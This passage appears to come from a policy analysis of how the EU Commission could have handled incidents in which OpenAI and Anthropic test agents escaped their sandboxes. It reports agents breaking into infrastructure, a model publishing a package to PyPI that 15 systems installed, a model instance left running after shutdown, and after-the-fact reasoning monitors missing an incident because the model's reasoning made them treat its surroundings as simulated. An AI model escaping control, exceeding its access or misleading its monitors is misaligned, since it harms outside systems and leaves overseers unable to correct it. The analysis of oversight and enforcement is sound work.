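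Earlier enforcement powers would have made little difference. If the Commission had already had its powers and had learned of the escape on 8 July, the usual ten working days for OpenAI's comments would have ended on 22 July, the day after OpenAI told the public. The Commission could have postponed the hearing because of the urgency and acted at once, but only if somebody had told it about the escape. OpenAI connected its agents with the breach on 20 July, so even an immediate report would have arrived a week after Hugging Face had cut them off.

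### Anthropic's runs were harder to catch

Anthropic's staff could also have stopped their tests at any time, but they didn't know anything was wrong. The earliest incident happened in January, and the company found it in August. No authority could have intervened during a run of 10 to 34 hours that the company itself wasn't watching closely.

An automatic control outside Anthropic did limit some of the harm. Mythos 5 had published its package on PyPI, a public software registry, whose security system removed it after about an hour. This prevented further installations, though 15 systems had already installed the package. PyPI didn't need to know that an AI model had written the package, or to decide whether the AI Act applied.

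Better monitoring at the company would have caught most, though perhaps not all, of these incidents. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the records of the first three incidents it had reported. The monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught them reliably. But monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated. A person reading the same reasoning might have made the same mistake and not pressed the stop button.

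### Stopping the agents would not have required a recall

OpenAI halted its agents without taking anything off the market or interrupting customers' access to its products. It ended the test runs, blocked the test and shut down the work that used its research models. The models ran only on the company's own computers, but shutting them down still took longer than might be expected. OpenAI reported all such work shut down by 23 July, then found another version of the model running and shut it down on 29 July.

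Article 93 lets the Commission restrict how a provider makes a model available on the market, but an internal test doesn't make a model available to anyone. The research model had no customers, so there was nothing to withdraw. Recalling GPT-5.6 Sol would have taken it away from businesses across the Union, but OpenAI's staff could have kept testing it in their own sandboxes.

A recall would be justified if the version that customers use were likely to do the same thing. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during this type of test by more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the safeguards on Fable 5 would have blocked the first three incidents it reported. Both results come from the companies' own tests. The Commission can check them by evaluating the models itself, and should do so before it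 considers removing either company's products from the market.

A binding commitment would be more useful for the tests themselves. OpenAI could offer to apply its 30-minute rule to every security test of a model it sells in the Union, and to keep a record of each alarm and the decision that followed. If the Commission made that commitment binding and OpenAI's staff again let a dangerous test continue, the Commission could reopen the case without first settling what the Act means by "research".
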